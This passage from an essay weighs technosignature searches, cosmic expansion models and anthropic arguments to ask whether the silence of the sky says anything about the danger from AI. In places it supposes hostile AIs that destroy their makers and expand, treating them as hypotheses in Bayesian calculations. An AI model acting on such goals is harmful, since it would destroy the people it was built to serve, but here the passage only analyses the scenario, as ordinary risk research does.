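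A nearby civilisation could use power on the scale of a planet, make no attempt to contact us and go unnoticed. Croft cites an estimate by Garrett that the Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz at somewhat lower frequencies, and that such a civilisation, known as Type I, would leak about 400,000. Croft's typical limit for a single star is 400 million, a thousand times higher.

| Search | Targets | Frequency | Weakest steady signal it could typically detect |
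|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 1,327 stars | 1.10–3.45 GHz | about 10¹³ W |
| LOFAR | about 400,000 systems | 110–190 MHz | about 10¹⁷ W |
| FAST | TRAPPIST-1 | 1.05–1.45 GHz | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ W |
| Croft | 210,191 stars | 2–4 GHz | about 8 × 10¹⁷ W, if spread over the band |

Laser searches have covered fewer targets. Breakthrough Listen has used telescopes in Hawaii and California to look for laser lines in the spectra of nearby stars. It has also looked for brief flashes in 30 hours of new observations and 110 hours of old ones from VERITAS, a telescope array in Arizona. Nobody has confirmed a signal. Zuckerman suspects that a century of ordinary stellar spectra would already rule out powerful lasers aimed at us from within several hundred light-years, but nobody has done the analysis. One uncertainty is whether astronomers would have noticed an unexpected line, so he suggests interviewing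 those who are still alive.

Despite his caution about radio, Zuckerman tentatively suggests that fewer than 100,000 civilisations in the Galaxy are trying hard to make contact. He estimates that the Galaxy has 20 billion old, single, Sun-like stars, of which 200,000 lie within 650 light-years. If there were 100,000 such civilisations, there would be one in that region on average, but the region would still be empty by chance 37 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent confidence, the limit would be about 300,000. Both limits assume that we have searched every wavelength the civilisations might use.

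### Waste heat

Astronomers can search for a civilisation's waste heat even if it sends no signals. If machines surrounded a star with a swarm of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson, the collectors would glow in the infrared. At about room temperature, the glow would be strongest at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. Dust around young stars and red giants gives off a similar infrared glow. Ellery notes that searches with two older infrared telescopes, IRAS and ISO, found no Dyson spheres.

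Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala in Sweden, searched about 5 million stars for Dyson spheres by combining visible-light measurements from the Gaia spacecraft with infrared surveys. In 2024 it reported seven small red stars with more infrared radiation than it could explain. Garrett and two colleagues soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared, and that such galaxies might account for all seven. Sharper radio images of one source later showed it to be a distant galaxy with an active black hole. The project has found no convincing Dyson sphere, though a swarm that catches only a small share of its star's light would be much harder to find.

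G-HAT looked for the same effect in whole galaxies, using the WISE infrared space telescope. Wright and colleagues cite its finding that none of 100,000 galaxies contained a civilisation using more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight. If those galaxies were independent, at most about 1 in 33,000 galaxies could have such a civilisation, with 95 per cent confidence. Wright and colleagues call the limit weak because 85 per cent is close to the most that any galaxy-wide technology could use.

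However, the limit is informative about AIs that want as much energy as possible. Even slow machines could cross a galaxy in a small part of its lifetime, so we would rarely catch them partway across. If such AIs arose in even one galaxy in a thousand and used nearly all the starlight, G-HAT should have found about a hundred of these galaxies. It could have missed all of them if the AIs used only a tenth of the starlight.

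### Probes in the solar system

Wright and colleagues point out that alien visitors needn't have settled here for good, so even Hart's Fact A, which seems to be the most secure observation, is open to question. Humans can reach any part of the Earth within days, yet most places show no obvious sign of us. If Fact A means only that there are no alien machines in the solar system today, it is uncertain because hardly anyone has looked.

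How large an object would have to be before we noticed it depends on where it is:

- **Earth orbit.** Tracking networks follow objects about 10 centimetres across in low orbits and about a metre across in geostationary orbit. They would still have to tell a probe from thousands of pieces of human debris.
- **Stable points near the Moon.** Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes photographed the gravitationally stable points along the Moon's orbit in the early 1980s. They found nothing down to a few metres across.
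- **The Moon.** NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed much of the surface, at best with about half a metre to each pixel. A machine a few metres across would cover only a few pixels, and few people have examined the pictures for artefacts. They also show nothing underground, where impacts or the makers might have buried something.
- **Asteroids.** Spacecraft have visited about twenty out of more than a million known. A 10-metre probe in the main belt, as dark as ordinary rock, would be about 400 times too faint for a single exposure by the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile. The probe would have to be about 200 metres across, and would then look like any other asteroid.

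Ellery's proposed search for the remains of old lunar reactors would require careful chemical measurements that no camera can make. Existing searches have done little to rule out the small, quiet machines that Ivliev expects.

Zuckerman draws a much stronger conclusion, proposing a limit of 10,000 civilisations in the Galaxy. He calculates that about 2 million old, single, Sun-like stars have passed within 100 light-years of us in the past 2 billion years, when the Earth's oxygen would have shown that it had life. If one in every 10,000 such stars had a civilisation that wanted contact, about 200 should have come near enough to send a probe. The same rate across the Galaxy would give 2 million civilisations, far above his limit. But the limit depends on assuming that every civilisation that wanted contact would send a probe, that the probe would remain in orbit near the Earth, and that we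 would know about it.

Astronomers have also listened for radio signals from 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) found no narrowband transmitter above 10 to 110 watts at the frequencies it could search. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) covered a narrower band and lowered the limit to about 3 milliwatts, far less than a mobile phone emits. It mentions seven rising signals that its checks did not reject as interference, but still treats the result as null. These limits are extremely strict, but they apply to only one object and do not rule out a probe that was not transmitting.

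### Probes that cross between galaxies

If probes can spread through one galaxy, they might also reach others. Kipping calculated how rare launches could be if the probes were still to fill much of the universe. His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which a galaxy launches an expansion, the speed u of the expansion, and the earliest possible launch time. In the model, the probes take over their own galaxy immediately after launch and spread outward in a sphere.

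The formula is easiest to follow if we ignore the expansion of the universe for a moment. A wave launched s years ago has radius us, and it has reached every galaxy within that radius. Adding up the launches over a total time T gives the average number of expansions that should have reached any one galaxy:

X = λT + (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies in a unit of volume. The first term covers launches in the galaxy itself and the second covers launches elsewhere. If launches are independent, the share of galaxies that machines have filled is

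f = 1 − e^(−X)

Half the galaxies are full when X is about 0.69.

The second term grows quickly. At a tenth of light speed, a wave that started 9.3 billion years ago would now have a radius of 930 million light-years and contain nearly a million galaxies. Kipping's full calculation allows for cosmic expansion, which lets early waves reach more galaxies because galaxies were closer together then. This calculation gives his figure of one launch per million galaxies for a half-filled universe. If launches couldn't begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, instead of 4.5 billion, the figure would be one per 240,000. With the earlier start and waves moving at nearly the speed of light, it would be one per billion.

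The universe also goes from nearly empty to nearly full fairly abruptly. A tenfold increase in launches raises X from 0.69 to 6.9 and the filled share from 50 to 99.9 per cent. At a tenth of light speed, that takes about one launch for every 10¹⁶ stars.

The model assumes that expansion never stops, slows down or leaves a galaxy alone, and that life like ours can't arise where the machines have been. The limit therefore doesn't depend on telescopes, but it applies only to aggressive expansion. Probes that watched living planets and left them undisturbed could be everywhere without contradicting it.

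A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objected that nobody knows whether a probe could survive a journey between galaxies or keep copying itself accurately. At a tenth of light speed, the trip to the Andromeda galaxy would take 25 million years, compared with the 200 years Ellery requires for a nearby star. If such trips are impossible, the calculation for the universe fails, but Hart's argument about our own Galaxy still applies.

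Kipping himself raises a more basic problem. In a universe that machines have almost filled, anyone like us would still find themselves in one of the gaps. Our existence therefore doesn't straightforwardly show that f is small. He considers a way of reasoning that favours universes with more observers. If launches become more common whenever species like ours do, the number of such species in untouched regions is proportional to

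λ × e^(−kλ)

where k depends on the speed and the time available. This is highest when kλ = 1, which makes f about 63 per cent. On this reasoning, we should expect machines to have filled more than half the universe already. Kipping's figures are therefore better understood as the launch rates at which the universe fills up than as a measured upper limit on launches.

Telescopes could provide more direct evidence if the machines gave off a lot of waste heat, but G-HAT's 100,000 galaxies might not be enough. At the density Kipping uses, that many neighbouring galaxies would fit in a sphere with a radius of about 440 million light-years. A single wave, or a single gap between waves, could be larger than that, so the galaxies can't count as 100,000 independent tests of expansion between galaxies. A better test would look for large regions where every galaxy is unusually red.

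### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations in the table can overlap, since different civilisations might meet different ends.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What astronomers have searched | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint extinction | Brief signals, then silence; perhaps ruins, but no machines still at work | Radio signals from some hundreds of thousands of stars, at limited powers and frequencies; almost no search for ruins | Active machines or transmitters much older than a few centuries, especially around several stars |
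| Replacement with visible expansion | Waste heat from many stars or whole galaxies; machines that eventually reach us | 100,000 galaxies, for use of more than 85 per cent of their starlight; about 5 million stars for Dyson spheres | No excess heat in a much larger sample of galaxies, down to a few per cent of their starlight, together with evidence that civilisations are common |
| Quiet machine expansion | Small probes, old mining sites or weak local signals | Some orbits near the Earth, photographs of the Moon, about twenty asteroids and a few interstellar objects | No artefacts after a thorough search of the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits down to about a metre, including below the surface |
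| Survival without expansion | Long-lived technology around single stars, with leakage, beacons or modest waste heat | Strong radio signals and large Dyson spheres, but not leakage like the Earth's | Probes or settlements that came from another star; or no leakage or heat from nearby stars in far more sensitive searches |
| Rarity of civilisations | No technology within reach of our instruments | All the searches above, whose null results fit | A confirmed technosignature from an independent civilisation nearby |

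## What the silence implies about the danger from AI

An empty sky should change our estimate of the danger from AI only if some outcomes of AI make an empty sky more likely than others do. Bayes' theorem turns this into a calculation. For each explanation H of the silence S,

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / P(S)

Here P(H) is the probability we gave the explanation before looking at the sky, and P(S | H) is the chance of silence if the explanation is true. P(S) is the sum of P(S | H) × P(H) over all the explanations.

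### A worked example

The priors in this table are illustrative. The likelihoods of 0.01 are based on the assumption that we would almost certainly have noticed an expanding civilisation. The searches so far don't justify that much confidence, but a strong assumption makes the effect easier to see.

| What other civilisations are like | Prior | Chance of silence | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
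| Rare | 0.4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Common, ending in joint extinction | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Common and quiet | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Common, with replacement and expansion | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Common, with makers who survive and expand | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Silence makes both kinds of expansion about 60 times less likely. They were equally probable before and remain so, so the silence isn't evidence for hostile AI over safe AI. The same would be true if our surveys were weaker. If expanding civilisations had a 50% chance of escaping our notice, for example, the last two rows would both end at 0.125. Silence would favour one kind of expansion over the other only if one were easier to detect.

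We can apply this to our own future by assuming that we face the same four fates in the same proportions if civilisations are rare, and counting the makers of quiet civilisations as survivors. Silence then lowers our chance of replacement from 33 to 22 per cent and raises our chance of joint extinction from 17 to 28 per cent. Our total chance of dying stays at 50 per cent.

The total danger stays the same because joint extinction and quiet survival have equal priors in the example. If the priors were 0.15 for joint extinction and 0.05 for quiet survival, the total would rise from 58 to 64 per cent. If they were reversed, it would fall from 42 to 36 per cent. Silence therefore raises the estimated danger if the makers of AI die more often in quiet outcomes than in visible ones, but nobody knows whether they do.

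### Bostrom's hope for a dead Mars

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing. He argues that if the Great Filter is ahead of us, we have no reason to think we will be luckier than the other species that reached our stage. Life that had arisen independently on Mars would show that at least one early step is easy, which makes a filter ahead more likely. A fossil fish would be worse news than a bacterium because it would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

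Suppose, in the worked example, that Martian life is ten times less likely if civilisations are rare. Finding it would then cut the probability of rarity from 0.66 to 0.16 and raise the probability of joint extinction from 0.17 to 0.41.

Bostrom suggests two signs that an early step was very improbable: it happened only once, and it took a long time after the conditions for it were in place. Sight and flight evolved several times, so they lack the first sign. Complex cells show both, since they seem to have evolved only once, about 1.8 billion years after simple ones. Hanson's burglar analogy implies that a long delay can show that a step was hard, but not how hard.

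A filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilisation. Bostrom therefore rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which some civilisations would escape by luck, and any collapse from which a civilisation recovers in a few thousand years. He thinks the best candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys its discoverers. His list of disasters includes a superintelligence with destructive goals. But if that superintelligence would expand, as the argument from instrumental convergence suggests, it belongs in the fourth row of the table, and the silence is evidence against it.

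Ivliev places the filter before the point when a civilisation's machines can maintain and extend their own industry in space. He counts today's work on using local resources and manufacturing in space as only an early precursor of such an industry, so this filter would still be ahead of us. An AI disaster would fit there, because machines that still depended on their makers would stop working once their makers were gone. However, Ivliev's main evidence is the absence of older civilisations that passed that point, and we would also expect this absence if hardly any civilisations arose.

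Bostrom accepts that there could be filters both behind and ahead of us, so we might be alone in the Galaxy and still be about to destroy ourselves.

### The missing machines as good news

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* reaches the opposite conclusion. It starts from two rules of thumb, that humanity isn't special and that steady trends tend to continue. If both held, AIs would have taken over many planets and grown until we could see them. The essay estimates that this would require 3 to 13 powers of ten more energy than humanity uses now, and our use has already grown by 7 powers of ten. Since we see nothing, growth probably stops earlier, and the essay concludes that we should worry about the Great Filter rather than an AI that consumes everything.

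A reader replied that the essay's argument deserves no weight, because civilisations that survived AI are missing too. The reader showed that someone could easily use the same evidence to argue the opposite: some civilisations must have wanted to expand, but none reached us, so something kills them, and AI is a leading candidate. This second argument has a similar flaw, because it overlooks the missing machines. The reader concluded that we were wrong to assume other star systems resemble ours.

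Silence lowered the chance of replacement in the worked example, so "no weight" goes slightly too far. But the chance that we survive and expand fell by just as much, so the essay can't use the silence to show that AI is safe.

Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with good evidence for both the Great Filter and hostile AI than with good evidence for only one. In his Bayesian models, the two dangers can't both destroy us, so evidence for one is evidence against the other.

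For example, suppose we are 90 per cent sure that a late filter will stop us, and give hostile AI and safety 5 per cent each. We then find evidence that is twice as likely if hostile AI will destroy us as it is if we are safe, and ten times as likely as it is if the filter will stop us. The chance of hostile AI rises to 30 per cent, but the chance of safety also rises, to 15 per cent, because the filter has become much less likely. This result depends on starting out nearly certain of a late filter, which the silence alone doesn't justify.

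### Rarity without a late filter

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, trace the paradox to putting single best guesses into the Drake equation. They illustrate the problem with nine unknown factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. If every factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

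Now suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but several factors may be very small at once. In a simulation that draws each factor at random from this range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time.

The real uncertainty is far larger. Sandberg and his colleagues give the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how the first cells formed. Their estimate of the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy then has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Before considering the silence, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the Galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. By these estimates, the worked example's prior of 0.4 for rarity is reasonable.

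Different kinds of silence raise the 52 per cent by very different amounts. If a search of 1,000 stars finds no civilisation, the figure rises to 53 per cent. The lack of galaxies whose inhabitants use most of their galaxy's starlight raises it to 66 per cent, and the lack of any lasting settlement near us raises it to 99.6 per cent.

Sandberg and colleagues also worked out which factors the silence should make us revise. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. The median lifetime of a civilisation falls by at most about half. They conclude that the silence is only "very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

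A simplified calculation shows why the silence changes our estimate of the early steps far more than our estimate of the late ones. Suppose the sky is silent only if the early and late steps together have a probability of no more than 10⁻²², and that either there is no late filter or only one civilisation in 10⁸ gets through it. Suppose also that the combined probability of the early steps is equally likely to be any of the 101 powers of ten from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The sky is then silent in 79 of these cases without a late filter and in 87 with one, so the silence raises the odds of a late filter by a factor of only 87/79, or about 1.1.

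If biologists could show that the early steps have a probability of at least 10⁻²², 23 possibilities would remain. Nine of them would give a silent sky if there is a late filter, but only one would if there isn't, so silence would favour the late filter by nine to one. Discoveries about the origin of life could therefore change what the silence implies more than another radio survey could.

The conclusion also depends on how uncertain we are about the future. Sandberg and colleagues assume only that between 1% and 100% of intelligent species become detectable. They acknowledge that their result could change if this fraction were radically uncertain, or the early factors were uncertain by less than 7 powers of ten. Someone who thinks AI might stop all but one civilisation in a billion should use a much wider range for the late steps, and would then have more reason to take the silence as a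 warning.

### We can exist only where expanders haven't arrived

As Kipping pointed out, if machines take over every planet they reach, species like ours can arise only where the machines haven't yet arrived. So far we have treated the Earth as a place picked at random, but the likelihood in the table should be the chance that *a civilisation at our stage* sees an empty sky. That may be much higher than the chance that a random place is empty.

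Suppose expansion is so fast that 90 per cent of civilisations at our stage see nothing coming. Replacing 0.01 with 0.9 in the last two rows gives posteriors of 0.42, 0.10, 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. These are almost the same as the priors, so the silence is nearly useless as evidence.

The silence might even make hostile AI more likely than safe AI. This could happen if makers who survive their AI leave inhabited planets alone, while hostile AIs take everything. People at our stage could then live within the makers' territory and would see signs of them everywhere, but nobody would live within a hostile AI's territory. Silence would therefore be strong evidence against considerate makers and very weak evidence against hostile AI. If the likelihood of silence is 0.9 under hostile AI and 0.01 under considerate makers, the posteriors are 0.23 and 0.003. This result depends entirely on guesses about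 how the two would behave, but the forum argument that missing machines are reassuring also depends on such guesses.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model of the universe around this selection effect. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and never disappears unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. No new grabby civilisation can arise inside its territory. The model has three parameters:

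- **The number of hard steps.** If life must complete n hard steps, the chance that it has done so by time T grows as Tⁿ. On average, the steps should divide the available time evenly, with a similar gap left at the end. On Earth, life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. These figures imply about 12 and 4 steps, and the model uses 6 as a middle value.
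- **The birth rate.** Hanson and his colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby, and treat the present date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations arise.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow civilisations would occupy huge, noticeable areas of our sky. Since we don't see any, grabby civilisations must expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, if they exist.

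The model is meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Many small stars will last for trillions of years. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilisations set a deadline, because a species that arises too late finds its part of the universe already taken.

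Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Another explanation for our early date is that planets around small stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and colleagues reply that this would have to be true of nearly all such planets, even though life might take many different routes.

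Suppose that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. In the model, we should then expect even one other quiet civilisation in the history of our Galaxy only if the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. We should expect one that is active now only if that chance is below about 1 in 10 million. Hanson and colleagues call such chances depressingly low, because the same odds might apply to us.

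We can't tell from the model whether quiet civilisations are extremely rare, in which case p could be high, or whether p is low. A low p would have to come from the extinction of both AIs and their makers, deliberate restraint or a failure to leave home. An AI that killed its makers and spread would not lower p, because it would count as grabby.

### Berezin's first arrival

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, uses a selection argument to suggest that the first life to achieve interstellar travel destroys all its competitors as it expands, possibly without intending to. He compares this to a construction crew that demolishes an anthill because the crew has no reason to protect it. One of his examples is a rogue AI that fills a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

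Since we are still here, Berezin thinks we are probably the first civilisation to arrive and will be the last to leave. He calls this future "even worse than extinction" because we, or something we build, would destroy the others.

Berezin's argument avoids the monocultural fallacy, since only the first civilisation has to behave this way. But he doesn't calculate how likely anyone is to be first, or how many others might start before the first expansion reached them. Hanson and colleagues calculate both and find many rivals across the universe. Berezin's argument also gives us no way to tell whether the destroyer will be humanity or its AI, so it has little bearing on whether AI will kill us.

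### The self-indication assumption

The selection effects so far concern where observers can live. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is more controversial, we should also prefer theories on which there are more observers like us. SIA weights each possible world by the number of people in it who could be you.

Xu explains the reasoning in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* with an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Before you know your room number, SIA favours tails by 100 to 1, because there are 100 times as many people you might be. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds become even, because only 1 per cent of the people created after tails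 would be in those rooms.

Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers in the actual world. Under SSA, heads and tails start out equally likely, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The same reasoning leads to the doomsday argument that if you are among the first humans, there will probably not be many more.

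### Grace's argument for a late filter

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) applied SIA to the Great Filter. SIA favours possible worlds in which many planets reach our stage, as they would if the early steps were easy. But the filter as a whole must be strong enough to keep the sky empty, so easier early steps would mean that more of the filter lies ahead of us.

The shift can be enormous. Suppose one star in 10²² gets through the whole filter. If the filter is entirely in our past, one star in 10²² reaches our stage. If half of it, measured in powers of ten, is still ahead, one star in 10¹¹ does, which is 100 billion times as many. Someone who initially gave this late filter a one-in-a-billion chance should now favour it by 100 to 1. Hanson responded to this argument in a post called *Very Bad News*.

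*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why SIA creates another doomsday argument here even though it cancels the original one. Once we know our stage, SIA counts only people at that stage, which excludes future generations but includes people on other planets who have come as far as we have.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA and SSA with a third principle, full non-indexical conditioning, which weights a world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences and usually gives similar results to SIA. At most one of the three can be right, but Grace found that they all tend to raise the estimated risk of extinction, though SSA's results depend on which observers belong to the group. In her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she argues that we should therefore expect larger filters ahead even without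 knowing which principle is right.

SIA counts against an AI that expands, just as it counts against makers who survive and expand, because either would take planets on which people like us could otherwise have arisen. A commenter on Grace's summary concludes that AI matters less, compared with other dangers, than we would otherwise think. This is right about an AI that replaces its makers and expands, but an AI that dies with its makers could still be the late filter.

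### The same argument on a cosmic scale

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, derive a similar result from a model of civilisations that expand between galaxies. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, q the fraction of them that go on to expand across the universe, and v the speed of expansion. The number of civilisations like ours that find themselves in empty space today is proportional to

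γ × e^(−γ q v³ s)

where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The first factor counts how often such civilisations arise, and the second is the share of space that expanders haven't reached.

Olson and Ord start by treating every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. Multiplying this by the number of civilisations like ours and adding up over a very wide range of γ gives

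∫ e^(−γ q v³ s) dγ ≈ 1 / (q v³ s)

SIA therefore divides the prior for q by q and the prior for v by v³. Someone who began with even odds between q = 0.5 and q = 0.005 should now favour the lower value by 100 to 1.

They show that this applies to every independent danger that each civilisation must survive before it can expand. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after that, both chances become smaller. Finding no expanding civilisations in a survey doesn't reverse the change in q. If we succeeded in starting such an expansion ourselves, that would reverse it, but by then the information wouldn't help us.

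However, q measures expansion regardless of who does it, so a planet whose hostile AI fills the universe counts as a success. The calculation reduces the chances of hostile and friendly expansion alike and doesn't favour either.

### The example with these corrections

SIA changes the worked example much more than the silence did. Suppose that a million times as many civilisations reach our stage in a universe where they are common as in one where they are rare. Suppose also that, if civilisations expand, 99 per cent of these never arise because expanders already hold their planets, and the rest see an empty sky. We then multiply the priors by 1, 1,000,000, 1,000,000, 10,000 and 10,000 and divide each result by the total.

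| What other civilisations are like | Prior | Silence alone | With selection, no SIA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.000002 |
| Common, ending in joint extinction | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Common and quiet | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Common, with replacement and expansion | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Common, with makers who survive and expand | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

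SIA almost eliminates rarity, which was the leading explanation. If we accept SIA, we can't take comfort from Sandberg and colleagues' finding that life may be rare. Joint extinction and a quiet life each become about as likely as not, and SIA gives no reason to think one more likely than the other. Hostile and safe expansion remain equally likely in every column.

### Why people dispute SIA

The standard objection to the self-indication assumption is the presumptuous philosopher, which Xu also describes. In this thought experiment, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers. Before they can do the experiment that would decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the larger universe is a trillion times as likely. Many people find this absurd. Defenders reply that the alternatives are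 worse. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any other view must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions.

Some people who accept SIA have also objected to Grace's argument. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author at first agreed with her, argues that the original form of her argument fails because it ignores time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, and if most civilisations reached our stage only recently, none would have had time to spread, even without a late filter. This is a good criticism of the simplest version, but Olson and Ord account for when civilisations arise and still find that SIA lowers q. Another critic, in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, withdrew his objection and accepted Grace's argument.

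Xu's own objection, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, is harder to answer. Grace assumes that everyone who seems to be at our stage lives on a real planet at that stage. But a civilisation that filled many galaxies could simulate its ancestors. If it created a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent situation as there would be real ones in a universe with a late filter, SIA would favour expansion by a trillion to one. We should then conclude that we are probably in a simulation, without any strong view about late filters in the world outside it.

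In the worked example, simulations on that scale would put nearly all the probability on the two kinds of expansion. The two kinds would be equally likely only if hostile AIs ran as many simulations of people like us as surviving makers did. The objection doesn't show that simulated people would be conscious or that anyone would create them. But someone who follows SIA can't easily ignore even a small chance of so many extra observers. Xu doesn't endorse SIA and prefers an approach based on what we should decide to do.

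This dispute also affects the grabby aliens model. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, while Olson and Ord use SIA. This is one reason similar models of civilisations expanding through the universe can lead to such different views of humanity's prospects.

SIA strongly favours slow expansion, because it divides the prior for an expansion speed v by v³. Someone who gave even odds to maximum speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light should become about 99.9 per cent sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord therefore suggest testing SIA by watching projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send tiny spacecraft to another star at 20 per cent of light speed. If much higher speeds came to look practical for long journeys, this would discredit either SIA or their model, and therefore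 also the added risk of extinction. A failed project would be much weaker evidence in SIA's favour, because new spacecraft often fail for lack of money or because of ordinary engineering problems.
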